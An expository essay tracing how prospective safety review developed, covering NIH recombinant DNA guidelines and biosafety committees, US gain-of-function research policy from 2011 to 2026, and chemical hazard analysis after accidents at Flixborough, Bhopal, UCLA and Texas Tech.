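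The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the experiment had created no hazard. Cook-Deegan notes that pBR322 turned out to be safer than the plasmid that replaced it, so in this instance the rule pushed the scientists towards the less safe material. Part of the trouble was that review moved slowly while the laboratories competed day by day. The RAC met quarterly, and NIH's office described itself as "desperately understaffed".

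The delay in making the breach public may have been more serious than the breach itself. Legislators did not know about the breach that spring, when Congress was considering bills to regulate the research. Cook-Deegan thinks the news might have led to stricter, more centralised regulation, though it might also have reassured people that scientists could find and correct their own mistakes.

### Relaxing the rules

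NIH did not substantially relax the rules until the end of 1978. By then scientists had several reasons to think the risk was low. Participants at a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut microbe. In tests published that year, weakened bacteria carrying pBR322 were among the safest combinations available. Researchers also showed that organisms exchange genes in nature, which made gene transfers in the laboratory seem less strange. By about 1982 NIH had left most of the remaining oversight to local committees.

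This evidence was stronger than an absence of accidents because it explained why the feared accident was unlikely. But it arrived slowly, partly because of the rules. Scientists could learn whether a hybrid was dangerous only by making it, and the guidelines restricted the most feared hybrids. Fredrickson wrote in his memoir that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". In the memoir's foreword, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the RAC, blames the delay more on the lack of a clear process for revising the first guidelines than on their strictness. By 1979 even Maxine Singer complained that NIH was too slow.

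The low risk also means that nobody can credit the committees with preventing an accident, since there may have been nothing to prevent.

### How a committee reviews an experiment today

The 1976 guidelines also created the IBCs, the local committees that still review this work. Suppose a researcher wants to put the gene for a fluorescent protein into salmonella so that the bacteria glow inside infected cells. The researcher first registers the experiment with the IBC, stating where the DNA comes from, what it does, which organism will carry it and what containment is planned. The researcher also makes the first risk assessment, as *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* explains, starting from the danger of ordinary salmonella and considering whether the new gene makes the bacterium more harmful or harder to treat.

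The committee then checks that assessment. It reviews the staff's training, the room, the safety equipment and the plan for a spill. It also sets the biosafety level, which for salmonella would normally be level 2. It can approve the experiment, ask for changes or refuse. The researcher cannot start without approval, and some later changes also need approval first. Some lower-risk experiments can begin as soon as the researcher registers them, and many routine procedures are exempt. A few experiments also need NIH's permission, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it.

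An IBC must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community. Members may not help approve their own projects. That rule would have kept Henry Bedson from reviewing his own smallpox work.

The institution must report significant accidents, illnesses and violations to NIH within 30 days. It must report a spill immediately if it clearly exposes someone at biosafety level 2, or may have exposed someone at level 3 or 4. This requirement therefore covers some near misses, mainly in laboratories that handle the most dangerous microbes.

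The guidelines are a condition of funding, not a regulation. But according to *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an institution that takes federal money for any recombinant DNA work must apply them to all such work, including privately funded projects. A company that takes no such money can ignore them unless a local ordinance applies.

The main weakness is that the technique determines whether NIH requires review, so the glowing salmonella needs it but an unmodified pathogen that may be far more dangerous does not. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that most IBCs review work with natural pathogens anyway, because their institutions choose to. In August 2026 NIH proposed to close the gap with a draft policy, described in its *Request for Comment*, that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. NIH took comments until 19 October and planned to publish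 a final version that autumn.

### How well the committees work

Martin Cline's case shows how a researcher can avoid review that applies only to a particular technique. Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting genes into patients' cells. At first, the institutional biosafety committee (IBC) and the human-subjects committee each deferred to the other. Cline's team then proposed cutting the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant, which removed the experiment from the IBC's jurisdiction. Cook-Deegan judges that this change arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work. In July 1980 Cline treated two patients, in Israel and Italy, with recombinant DNA but told them he was not using it. The day after he finished, UCLA's human-subjects committee rejected his plan.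 He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

Cline's deception was an extreme case, but honest researchers can also give a committee too little information. *A Changing World in Gene Therapy Research* notes that IBCs sometimes struggle to get the information they need to assess clinical trials.

Evidence that IBC review reduces accidents is thin. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* reports a 2024 survey on risky biological research that was sent to 1,096 IBC contacts and biosafety professionals, of whom 541 replied. Respondents rated effectiveness on a five-point scale. These ratings show what people who help run the system think of it, but they don't measure how many infections it prevents. Directly comparing institutions with and without a committee would be hard, because every US institution that takes federal money for this research must have one.

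Institutions used to have to release IBC minutes only on request, but they must now post the approved minutes of all meetings held since 1 June 2025, according to the CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. Outsiders could use these minutes to see how often a committee asks for changes or refuses approval, though not what would have happened without the committee's review.

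### Why review came first

The field was small enough that most of its leading people could fit into one chapel at Asilomar. Early on, they depended on a few laboratories for supplies, including Boyer's group, a major source of the enzyme that made joining DNA easy. A scientist who ignored the pause would have had to hide the work from colleagues, suppliers and journals.

The field's small size was not enough by itself to ensure caution, however. In 1971 Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, hesitated to share hybrid viruses that he thought might be dangerous, and Watson listed ways he could force Lewis to share them. NIH later required recipients to sign an agreement to take precautions, but Fredrickson records that a number of them failed to keep it.

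The 1976 guidelines had more force because NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research. A scientist who broke the rules risked losing the grants that kept a laboratory open. NIH could also act without waiting for Congress.

Experts could easily picture the hazard. Nobody had seen *E. coli* spread tumour genes, but biologists knew that the bacterium lived in the gut, that SV40 caused tumours in hamsters and that laboratory workers caught infections. While Berg was deciding what to do in 1971, he visited an NIH building dedicated to scientists who had died of diseases caught in their research. Past infections helped people foresee this hazard. They had also led to precautions that could be reused, and the virus panel at Asilomar proposed adapting the National Cancer Institute's existing rules.

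Finally, the pause held research back only a little. It lasted about seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975, and covered only some experiments. The guidelines slowed research more, but Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set it back by two or three years at most. Some of the precautions were also worth having whether or not the original fear was justified. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that Berg later counted better physical safety in laboratories among the meeting's most important results.

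### What the critics say

Some critics argue that the scientists defined the problem so that only scientists could solve it. David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but Yi reports that they did not. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, argued in a letter circulated during the meeting that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

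The best defence of leaving out eugenics and war is that the participants barely agreed on containment in three and a half days, and would probably have agreed on nothing if they had taken up those subjects too. That is a fair defence of one meeting, but a weaker excuse for the following years, when critics asked for more public representation and NIH still published guidelines close to the experts' recommendations. NIH added a wider range of members to the RAC only in late 1978, after the health secretary pressed for it.

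A second complaint concerns the patents. Cohen and Boyer signed the July 1974 letter, and in November Stanford applied for a patent on their method. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the safety discussions, but most people at Asilomar did not. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The patents eventually earned the two universities more than $100 million, according to NHGRI, the US genome research institute.

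Cohen replied that he would not gain personally and that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of a licence. The participants should have known about the patent application. It is harder to show that the application shaped the rules, which were strict and opposed by Cohen in the vote. Commercial pressure is easier to see in the later race for the insulin gene.

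Scientists also lobbied against legislation, which is partly why Congress passed none of the sixteen bills its members introduced over a few years. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Watson came to regret supporting the pause and campaigned against any law. Cook-Deegan considers the lack of a law fortunate, because a rigid one would have been hard to loosen when the risk proved low. But without a law, NIH had to police research that it also paid for. Walters thinks this arrangement worked reasonably well but still sees good arguments for separating the two jobs. Private companies also remained outside the rules, though by 1980 Genentech and Eli Lilly were voluntarily sending proposals to the RAC.

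## Research on enhanced pathogens, 2011 to 2026

In 2011, thirty-five years after NIH issued its first recombinant DNA guidelines, the United States still had no general policy on experiments that could make a microbe more likely to cause a pandemic. Two teams of flu researchers brought the gap to public attention that year. The government has since rewritten its rules for such work repeatedly, mostly because nobody has found a satisfactory way to define which experiments the rules should cover.

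### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Virologists feared that it might one day mutate and begin to. Ron Fouchier, at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, separately looked for mutations that would let it spread this way, so that health authorities could watch for them. Each team altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use in place of humans. The US government helped fund both projects. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*, and the teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

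The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, reviewed both papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals leave out the details that would help someone misuse the work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding publicly funded results on such grounds after scientists had submitted them. The board had no power to enforce its advice, and in March 2012 it reversed its position, voting unanimously for publishing a revised version of one paper in full and 12 to 6 for the other (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

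This was not prospective review. The board could influence who learned to make the viruses, but the viruses already existed.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, and on experiments with the strains that already spread between ferrets. They defended their work as safe and important, and said the pause would allow time for discussion. It lasted about a year. Two laboratories had already made the transmissible strains by then, unlike in 1974, when Paul Berg's group called for a pause before anyone had done the experiments it feared most.

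### The first two triggers

In March 2012 the government issued a policy on "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that others could use to cause harm. The policy applied to experiments that met this general definition, involved one of 15 listed microbes and toxins, and were likely to produce one of seven effects, such as making the microbe easier to transmit. The funding agency weighed the risks and benefits of these experiments and could refuse to fund them. H5N1 was on the list, so the policy would have covered the ferret experiments if it had existed when the scientists proposed them. But as Epstein notes, the policy held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than research that might do far less damage.

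In February 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH and CDC, added a stricter framework. It covered only experiments "reasonably anticipated" to let H5N1 spread between mammals through respiratory droplets. HHS reviewed these proposals itself because an agency that wanted to fund a project could not judge it independently. If HHS refused, the agency could not fund the work.

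A proposal had to meet the framework's seven conditions. The first was that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. The research question had to matter greatly to public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. The researchers had to be able to manage the risks of accident and of theft or misuse, and they had to expect to share the results widely. The funding arrangement had to allow proper oversight.

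Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. If a scientist designs a virus that evolution would almost certainly never produce, studying it does little to prepare anyone for a natural outbreak, and any outbreak of that virus would most likely come from the laboratory. The principle is sound, but it depends on reviewers' ability to judge what evolution might do.

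In early 2013 Chinese health authorities reported deaths from a different bird flu, H7N9, which raised the same fear of a mutation that would let it spread between people. The new framework's trigger was too narrow to cover H7N9, so HHS extended the framework to include it that August.

### The accidents of 2014

In 2014 three lapses came to light at NIH and CDC. Staff had shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, which may have exposed other workers. Vials of smallpox virus turned up that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier, soon after Janet Parker's death in Birmingham. A culture of mild bird flu also contained deadly H5N1.

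None of these near misses involved an experiment to make a pathogen more dangerous. Even so, on 17 October 2014 the White House paused funding for projects likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Agency heads could exempt a project only if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

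Epstein describes the pause as a response to the lapses. The White House had also issued rules on how institutions must oversee dual-use research on 24 September, three weeks before the pause, but these were not a response to the lapses, because officials had already published a draft in 2013. A historian who had only the dates of the two policies would probably attribute both to the accidents.

Pausing one kind of research after accidents in another was defensible. The lapses were evidence about the chance that an enhanced flu virus would escape from a laboratory, though not about the harm it would do outside. NIH and CDC should have had some of the best safety procedures in the country, so if their staff could mislay smallpox, it was hard to assume that others would never lose control of an enhanced virus.

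The government singled out this research after the lapses partly because it had been controversial since 2011. After the accidents, a group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential and that laboratories could do it safely. The accidents made people much more willing to listen to the critics. Without the earlier dispute, the same accidents might have led only to better procedures for killing anthrax and searching freezers.

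### The 2017 framework

The pause lasted more than three years, until December 2017. In that time the National Academies held two symposia, the contractor Gryphon Scientific analysed the risks and benefits, and the biosecurity board wrote recommendations. HHS then replaced the pause with a new review framework.

The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be highly transmissible, capable of spreading uncontrollably among people, and highly virulent. It counted as enhanced if it resulted from increasing a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* quotes the definition as excluding microbes found in nature "regardless of their pandemic potential".

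An agency considering whether to fund a project referred the proposal to HHS if it reasonably anticipated that the work would create, transfer or use such a pathogen. HHS reviewers assessed the risks, the benefits and the laboratory's ability to work safely, then sent the agency a recommendation. The recommendation was not binding, so HHS had less power than it had under the 2013 framework.

By January 2023 the department had reviewed three proposals, all from NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. Three in about five years may mean that scientists rarely propose such work, or equally that agencies read the definition narrowly and referred few proposals. The number of referrals doesn't show which, because nobody outside the agencies knew how many borderline proposals the agencies had not referred.

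Congress had ordered a study of the system in its 2020 coronavirus relief act. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published the resulting report, *Public Health Preparedness*, in 2023. GAO recommended that HHS write down a standard for "reasonably anticipated", as the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* explains. It also recommended that HHS tell the public who carried out the reviews and what expertise they had. HHS had not acted on these recommendations by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

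### Replaced twice

COVID-19 made the subject more urgent and more political. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory, while others think the evidence points to animals. The government has replaced its policy twice since the pandemic began, while the origin remained unresolved.

In May 2024 the White House merged its rules on dual-use research and on enhanced pathogens into one policy with a wider scope. Research institutions were especially eager to see how NIH, which funds most of the work covered, would apply the policy, according to an article distributed by COGR, an association of such institutions. Epstein identifies two weaknesses. Like every earlier version, the policy applied only to government-funded research. It also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, so reviewers could in theory approve creating a pandemic virus with no counterpart in nature if the benefits seemed large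 enough.

A year later, in May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement and, in the meantime, a suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function research". Biologists use "gain of function" for almost any change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait. NIH, in a notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, described the dangerous kind as work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible. NIH suspended funding in June. The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026).

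The replacement is the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It goes beyond review and prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously damage society:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity, or a vaccine's protection, against it;
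- making it resistant to treatment or prevention, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Research that only "could potentially" lead to one of these outcomes is allowed after review. The researcher must first state in writing whether the project might qualify. If it might, the researcher and a committee of at least five people at the institution, separate from the IBC, analyse the risks and benefits. A single national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. Each year, that body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers said would not qualify. These audits could show how much dangerous work goes undeclared, which nobody could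 tell from the three referrals under the old framework.

The policy also requires researchers to stop immediately if their work may have crossed into the banned category during an experiment, and to report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to recognise and report such work can lose up to five years of federal funding for the life sciences.

Little of this was working by late November 2026. The national body was due by 18 October and the agencies' detailed guidance by 17 November, though another passage of the policy allows the agencies until mid-January. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, *Immediate*, still showed the policy as awaiting guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) had announced in July that the suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH set its own requirements, so by late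 November some had been on hold for 17 months.

### Where to draw the line

The trigger has grown, shrunk and grown again since 2012.

| Rule | Trigger | Who judges | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 policy | One of 15 listed agents and one of seven effects | Funding agency | Can refuse funding |
| 2013 framework | H5N1, later also H7N9, made transmissible between mammals through the air | HHS | Can block funding |
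| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS or MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible | Agency heads, for exemptions only | No funding without an exemption |
| 2017 framework | Enhanced pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent | HHS, if the agency refers the project | Recommends |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, seven outcomes and serious harm to society | Researcher, institution, national body and funding agency | Ban, or review and recommendation |

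Supporters of a broad trigger can point to gaps in narrow ones. The 2013 framework did not cover H7N9 until HHS amended it. In 2023 the biosecurity board warned that the 2017 emphasis on "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent pathogens could overlook some research, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The worry is reasonable, because a virus that kills one percent of the ten million people it infects causes 100,000 deaths, while one that kills half of the thousand people it infects causes 500.

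The case for a narrow trigger is that ordinary microbiology often involves gains of function. Scientists grow bacteria with antibiotics to learn how resistance develops, and they adapt human viruses to infect mice to test vaccines. Both procedures can produce an outcome on the 2026 list. The requirement of serious harm to society should exclude most such work, but researchers must judge this in advance, with years of funding at stake. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins University, told the journalists behind the Chinese report that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Critics also question the suspension of tuberculosis projects, since the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

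The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that stopping broad categories of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It is hard to say how much the country would lose, since GAO's 2026 report found broad agreement that this research can be dangerous, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments.

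A broader trigger for review catches more dangerous projects but delays more harmless ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 proposals are dangerous. A narrow trigger sends ten proposals to review, six of them dangerous. A broad trigger sends all ten dangerous proposals and five percent of the other 9,990, or about 500 harmless ones. If each harmless project waits 90 days, catching the four additional dangerous projects involves a total delay of 45,000 days, or about 123 years of research time. That delay may be justified if one of the four could start a pandemic, but may not be if the worst outcome is a sick laboratory worker.

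The delay to harmless projects depends as much on the speed of review as on the breadth of the definition. If reviewers could clear each of the 500 harmless projects in a week, the combined delay would fall to about ten years. The 2025 suspension had a broad definition and no working review body, so a harmless project that fell under it had no ordinary way to be cleared.

A trigger also depends on predicting the result of an experiment before anyone has done it. Scientists for Science argued in 2014 that such research often produces unexpected results, which makes its risks and benefits hard to assess. That is a good reason to distrust precise forecasts, but it is also a reason to avoid a narrow trigger, which will miss results the researchers did not expect.

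The 2026 policy goes some way towards the standard that GAO wanted. Research has the potential for a listed outcome if relevant experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that determines whether an experiment is banned or reviewed. A scientist who sees a five percent chance of making a virus more transmissible cannot tell which would apply. The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could be too lax or too strict in practice.

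The ban may be easiest to apply to mirror organisms, which nobody has made. These would be microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and in theory they could threaten every living thing. The policy lists creating them among the prohibited ways of making an agent more harmful. This rule was based on foresight rather than an accident or near miss, and scientists disagree about whether it is premature. It applies only to federally funded work, and it generally leaves scientists free to design organisms on a computer.

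## Chemistry: the deaths and explosions behind hazard analysis

Chemical engineers knew how to look for hazards in a process well before any government required them to. Engineers at the British company ICI developed the best-known method in the 1960s. American law made hazard analysis compulsory for dangerous industrial processes in 1992, after disasters in England, India and Texas. That law did not cover university laboratories, and many of them reconsidered how they worked only after a research assistant died in 2009.

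### Flixborough, Bhopal and the 1992 rule

In March 1974 engineers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, but nobody properly calculated whether the pipe could withstand the forces on it. On 1 June, a Saturday when most of the office staff were at home, the pipe gave way. Tens of tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people.

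On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank and released a cloud of poisonous gas that killed thousands of people in the neighbouring districts. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the tank cool, but its operators had shut it down. The flare for burning off escaping gas was out of service for repairs.

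In 1990 the US Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, to write a rule on processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. The same law created the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate or fine anyone. OSHA published the final rule in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), more than seven years after Bhopal. By then an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, had killed 23 workers, so it is hard to say how much of the rule was due to Bhopal alone. These disasters persuaded governments to require hazard analysis, but they were not the source of the method, which careful companies were already using.

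### How a hazard analysis works

The method that ICI developed is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Suppose a team is studying a reactor that would overheat without a steady flow of cooling water. The team works through it like this:

1. Divide the process into parts and write down what each should do. The cooling pipe, for example, should deliver 100 litres a minute.
2. Ask how each part could deviate, using prompt words such as "no", "less", "more" and "reverse". For the pipe, the first deviation is no flow.
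3. List the causes. The pump could fail, or somebody could close the wrong valve.
4. Work out the consequences. The reactor overheats, the pressure rises and the vessel bursts.
5. List the safeguards and check that they would work. A temperature alarm is little help if it runs on the same power supply as the failed pump.
6. Give a named person the job of closing each gap by a certain date, for example by fitting a second pump.
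7. Repeat the analysis when the process changes.

A new analysis of the altered plant at Flixborough would have included checking whether the temporary pipe could withstand the pressure. Anyone who checked the safeguards at Bhopal would have found the refrigeration off and the flare disconnected.

OSHA requires the employer to compile written information about the process before the analysis, and to consult workers on how to carry out the analysis. The Teamsters union's guide *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* explains that the team must consider earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, human error and the failure of each control, and must update the analysis at least every five years. A parallel rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *Process hazard analysis*, requires the owner to resolve the team's findings promptly, record how it did so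 and write a schedule for the remaining work.

This is close to prospective review but somewhat weaker. The team usually works for the company that wants to run the process, and it can't forbid the company to start. Its influence comes from the written record, because a manager who ignores a finding must leave evidence of it. The method also depends on what the team's members know. If none of them knows that two chemicals react violently, the team will not list mixing them as a danger, however many prompt words it uses.

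### The laboratory standard of 1990

The 1992 rule applies to listed chemicals above certain quantities, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. Few university laboratories hold anything like that much. Laboratories have their own OSHA rule, which dates from January 1990. CSB's 2011 report, *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, describes that rule's history.

OSHA had previously controlled chemicals mainly by limiting workers' exposure to each one. That suited factories, where people handle large amounts of a few substances in the same way every day. Laboratory workers handle small amounts of many substances and often change their procedures. The American Chemical Society (ACS), the chemists' professional body, did much to persuade OSHA that laboratories needed different rules. The resulting standard lets each employer write its own "chemical hygiene plan", a document setting out safe practices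 for its laboratories.

The standard includes a form of prospective review. Each plan must state which laboratory procedures need the employer's approval before anyone begins them. But the employer chooses which procedures to list, so it can require approval for very few.

The larger gap is that the standard deals mostly with chemicals that poison people or cause cancer. It mentions fires and explosions only under staff training, and does not require employers to carry out a hazard analysis for either. OSHA knew the plans would not cover every laboratory hazard, but believed that training and its other safety rules would be enough.

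Chemical engineers in industry had a 550-page manual describing 12 methods of hazard evaluation, with worked examples, but the CSB found no comprehensive equivalent for research laboratories. Industry forbids working alone in laboratories, yet in a 2010 ACS survey, 70.5 percent of faculty and 52.1 percent of graduate students said they did so often or occasionally. *Laboratory Safety and Research Productivity* (Galasso, Luo and Zhu, 2023) cites that survey in a study of what happened after the best-known laboratory death in the United States.

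### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant in Patrick Harran's organic chemistry laboratory at UCLA, was using a syringe to transfer tert-butyllithium from a bottle to a flask. The chemical catches fire when it touches air. The plunger came out of the barrel, the liquid ignited and her synthetic sweater caught fire. She was not wearing a protective lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

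California's workplace safety regulator concluded that Sangji had not received the training the state required. Its investigator also found that the university's safety department knew staff in almost all the laboratories routinely went without lab coats, and regarded this as "part of the culture". The university knew about the hazard and already had inspectors, so more knowledge would not have helped much. But no rule required anyone to examine this particular procedure before Sangji began it.

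The table below is a hazard analysis of the transfer, written for illustration. It covers the questions a chemist and a colleague might have asked in half an hour.

| Step | What could go wrong? | What would follow? | What would prevent it or limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the quantity | The job needs more liquid than the syringe can safely hold | An overfilled syringe, or several risky transfers | A smaller batch, or a sealed tube that moves the liquid under gas pressure |
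| Fill the syringe | The plunger comes out | The liquid spills and ignites | A syringe much larger than the dose; practice with a harmless liquid |
| Carry the liquid to the flask | The needle drips or blocks | A small fire at the tip | A short distance to move; no other flammable liquids nearby |
| Handle a spill | The fire reaches the worker's clothes | Severe burns | A flame-resistant coat and no synthetic clothing |
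| Get help | Nobody nearby knows what to do | The burning continues | A trained colleague at hand and a safety shower within reach |

Such a table can easily include the failure that happened when it is written after the event. Beforehand, the plunger would have been one worry among perhaps twenty. Still, foreseeing the problem would not have required much imagination, since anyone who has pulled a syringe plunger too far knows that it comes out.

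The table also shows why the lab coat, which received much of the attention, was the last precaution to rely on. Safety engineers rank protective clothing below other precautions because it works only if people choose the right clothing and wear it every time. A smaller batch or a sealed transfer would have reduced the danger even to someone who forgot the coat. Practising with a harmless liquid would have resembled the training at Camp Detrick sixty years earlier, where staff practised with harmless bacteria.

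### The explosion at Texas Tech

After Sangji's death, many universities reviewed how they handled chemicals that ignite in air. Those reviews were too narrow to help a laboratory at Texas Tech University, whose chemicals exploded for other reasons. The laboratory was making new explosives for a research programme on detecting them, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch. They told some students in conversation and assumed that senior students would tell the others. None of the students the CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

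A fifth-year graduate student and a first-year student he was mentoring had several tests to run on a new compound, and they worried that separate batches might differ. Each test used only a few milligrams, or at most about 20, but they decided to make about ten grams at once, a hundred times the limit. No policy required them to ask the professors. They had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet, and they assumed that larger amounts would behave the same way.

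On 7 January 2010 the older student put about half of the batch in a mortar, wetted it with a solvent and broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir it once more without putting them back on. The mixture detonated, and he lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

The CSB found two warnings from about three years earlier in the same research groups. In one, a reaction began to give off gas with loud bangs, and the frightened student ran away. People concluded that a student should stay to brief the emergency services, but nobody seems to have asked why she had started the reaction without a hazard analysis. In the other, a student mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor discovered this at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller portions.

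The student who lost his fingers was working in the laboratory at the time of the 30-gram mistake and saw the professor deal with it. Three years later he made ten grams on purpose. He may have remembered that 30 grams had done no harm and felt reassured, as people did after near misses in experiments, but the CSB's report does not say what he thought. Nobody reported the mistake outside the research groups, and some students who joined later had never heard of it.

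### A review body for everything except explosives

Texas Tech already had an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), like those that NIH created in 1976. The contracts for the explosives programme required committees to approve work on human subjects, laboratory animals or recombinant DNA in advance, but required no approval for making explosives. The two students therefore did not have to fill in a form to work with ten grams of explosive, though they might have had to fill one in to put a new gene into a harmless bacterium.

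The university's own chemical hygiene plan had the same gap. It followed the 1990 OSHA standard, although Texas public universities did not have to. It provided for advance approval of some procedures, but only those involving health hazards such as carcinogens. The professors knew the plan existed but had not read all of it.

Inspectors visited the chemistry laboratories and often found violations, but they could not close a laboratory. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them. The safety office reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over the professors. The office did not have to send its findings to anyone who had that authority.

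After the explosion, every university in the programme voluntarily stopped its explosives work. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere, while outside experts reviewed written procedures. The experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams per batch because the US Navy had judged that this much could injure someone but not permanently. Texas Tech's professors chose 50 milligrams. The university also extended its IBC's reviews to explosives work and moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money.

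The Department of Homeland Security also began to require a research safety plan, including independent expert review, from the university centres it funds. It could have done so when it signed the original agreement in 2008, but that agreement only made the university responsible for researchers' safety. NIH had shown in 1976 that a funding agency can require review before an accident, though molecular biologists had asked it for rules. Nothing in the CSB's account suggests that the explosives researchers asked the department for any.

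### Prosecution, settlement and guidance

In December 2011 the Los Angeles district attorney charged Harran and the University of California's governing board with wilfully violating safety regulations. According to Galasso and colleagues, it was the first criminal case against a university professor over laboratory safety.

The university settled in July 2012. It accepted responsibility for the accident, set up a scholarship in Sangji's name, paid the regulator's legal costs and agreed to safety measures on all its campuses. Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. In June 2014 he agreed to teach organic chemistry to school leavers from poor districts for five years, do 800 hours of other community service, speak to UCLA students about safety and pay $10,000 to the burn centre that had treated Sangji. A judge dismissed the charges in 2018.

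UCLA had begun to change its safety practices long before the charges. Within 30 days of the accident, experts inspected more than 300 laboratories, storerooms and workshops in the chemistry department. Attendance at safety classes rose from 3,327 in 2007 to 21,789 in 2012, and annual inspections rose from about 1,100 in 2008 to about 4,500 in 2012. The University of California also extended its requirement for written operating procedures to about 1,000 chemicals.

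A written procedure for each chemical is useful, but it is not a hazard analysis of each experiment. At Texas Tech, the danger came from the decision to make a hundred times the permitted amount. A written procedure for the chemical would have helped only if it had stated the limit and the students had read it.

National guidance came more slowly. In October 2011 the Board asked the ACS to write guidelines on hazard evaluation for laboratories and asked OSHA for a bulletin on fires and explosions (CSB, 2011). It did not ask OSHA to add a hazard analysis requirement to the 1990 standard. The ACS published a report on safety culture in 2012, and a CSB presentation (2014) lists the publication of the laboratory guidelines. The guidelines are advisory, so universities are not legally required to follow them. Texas Tech set up an online system for reporting near misses in 2014, according to CSB's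 *Status Change Summary* (2015).

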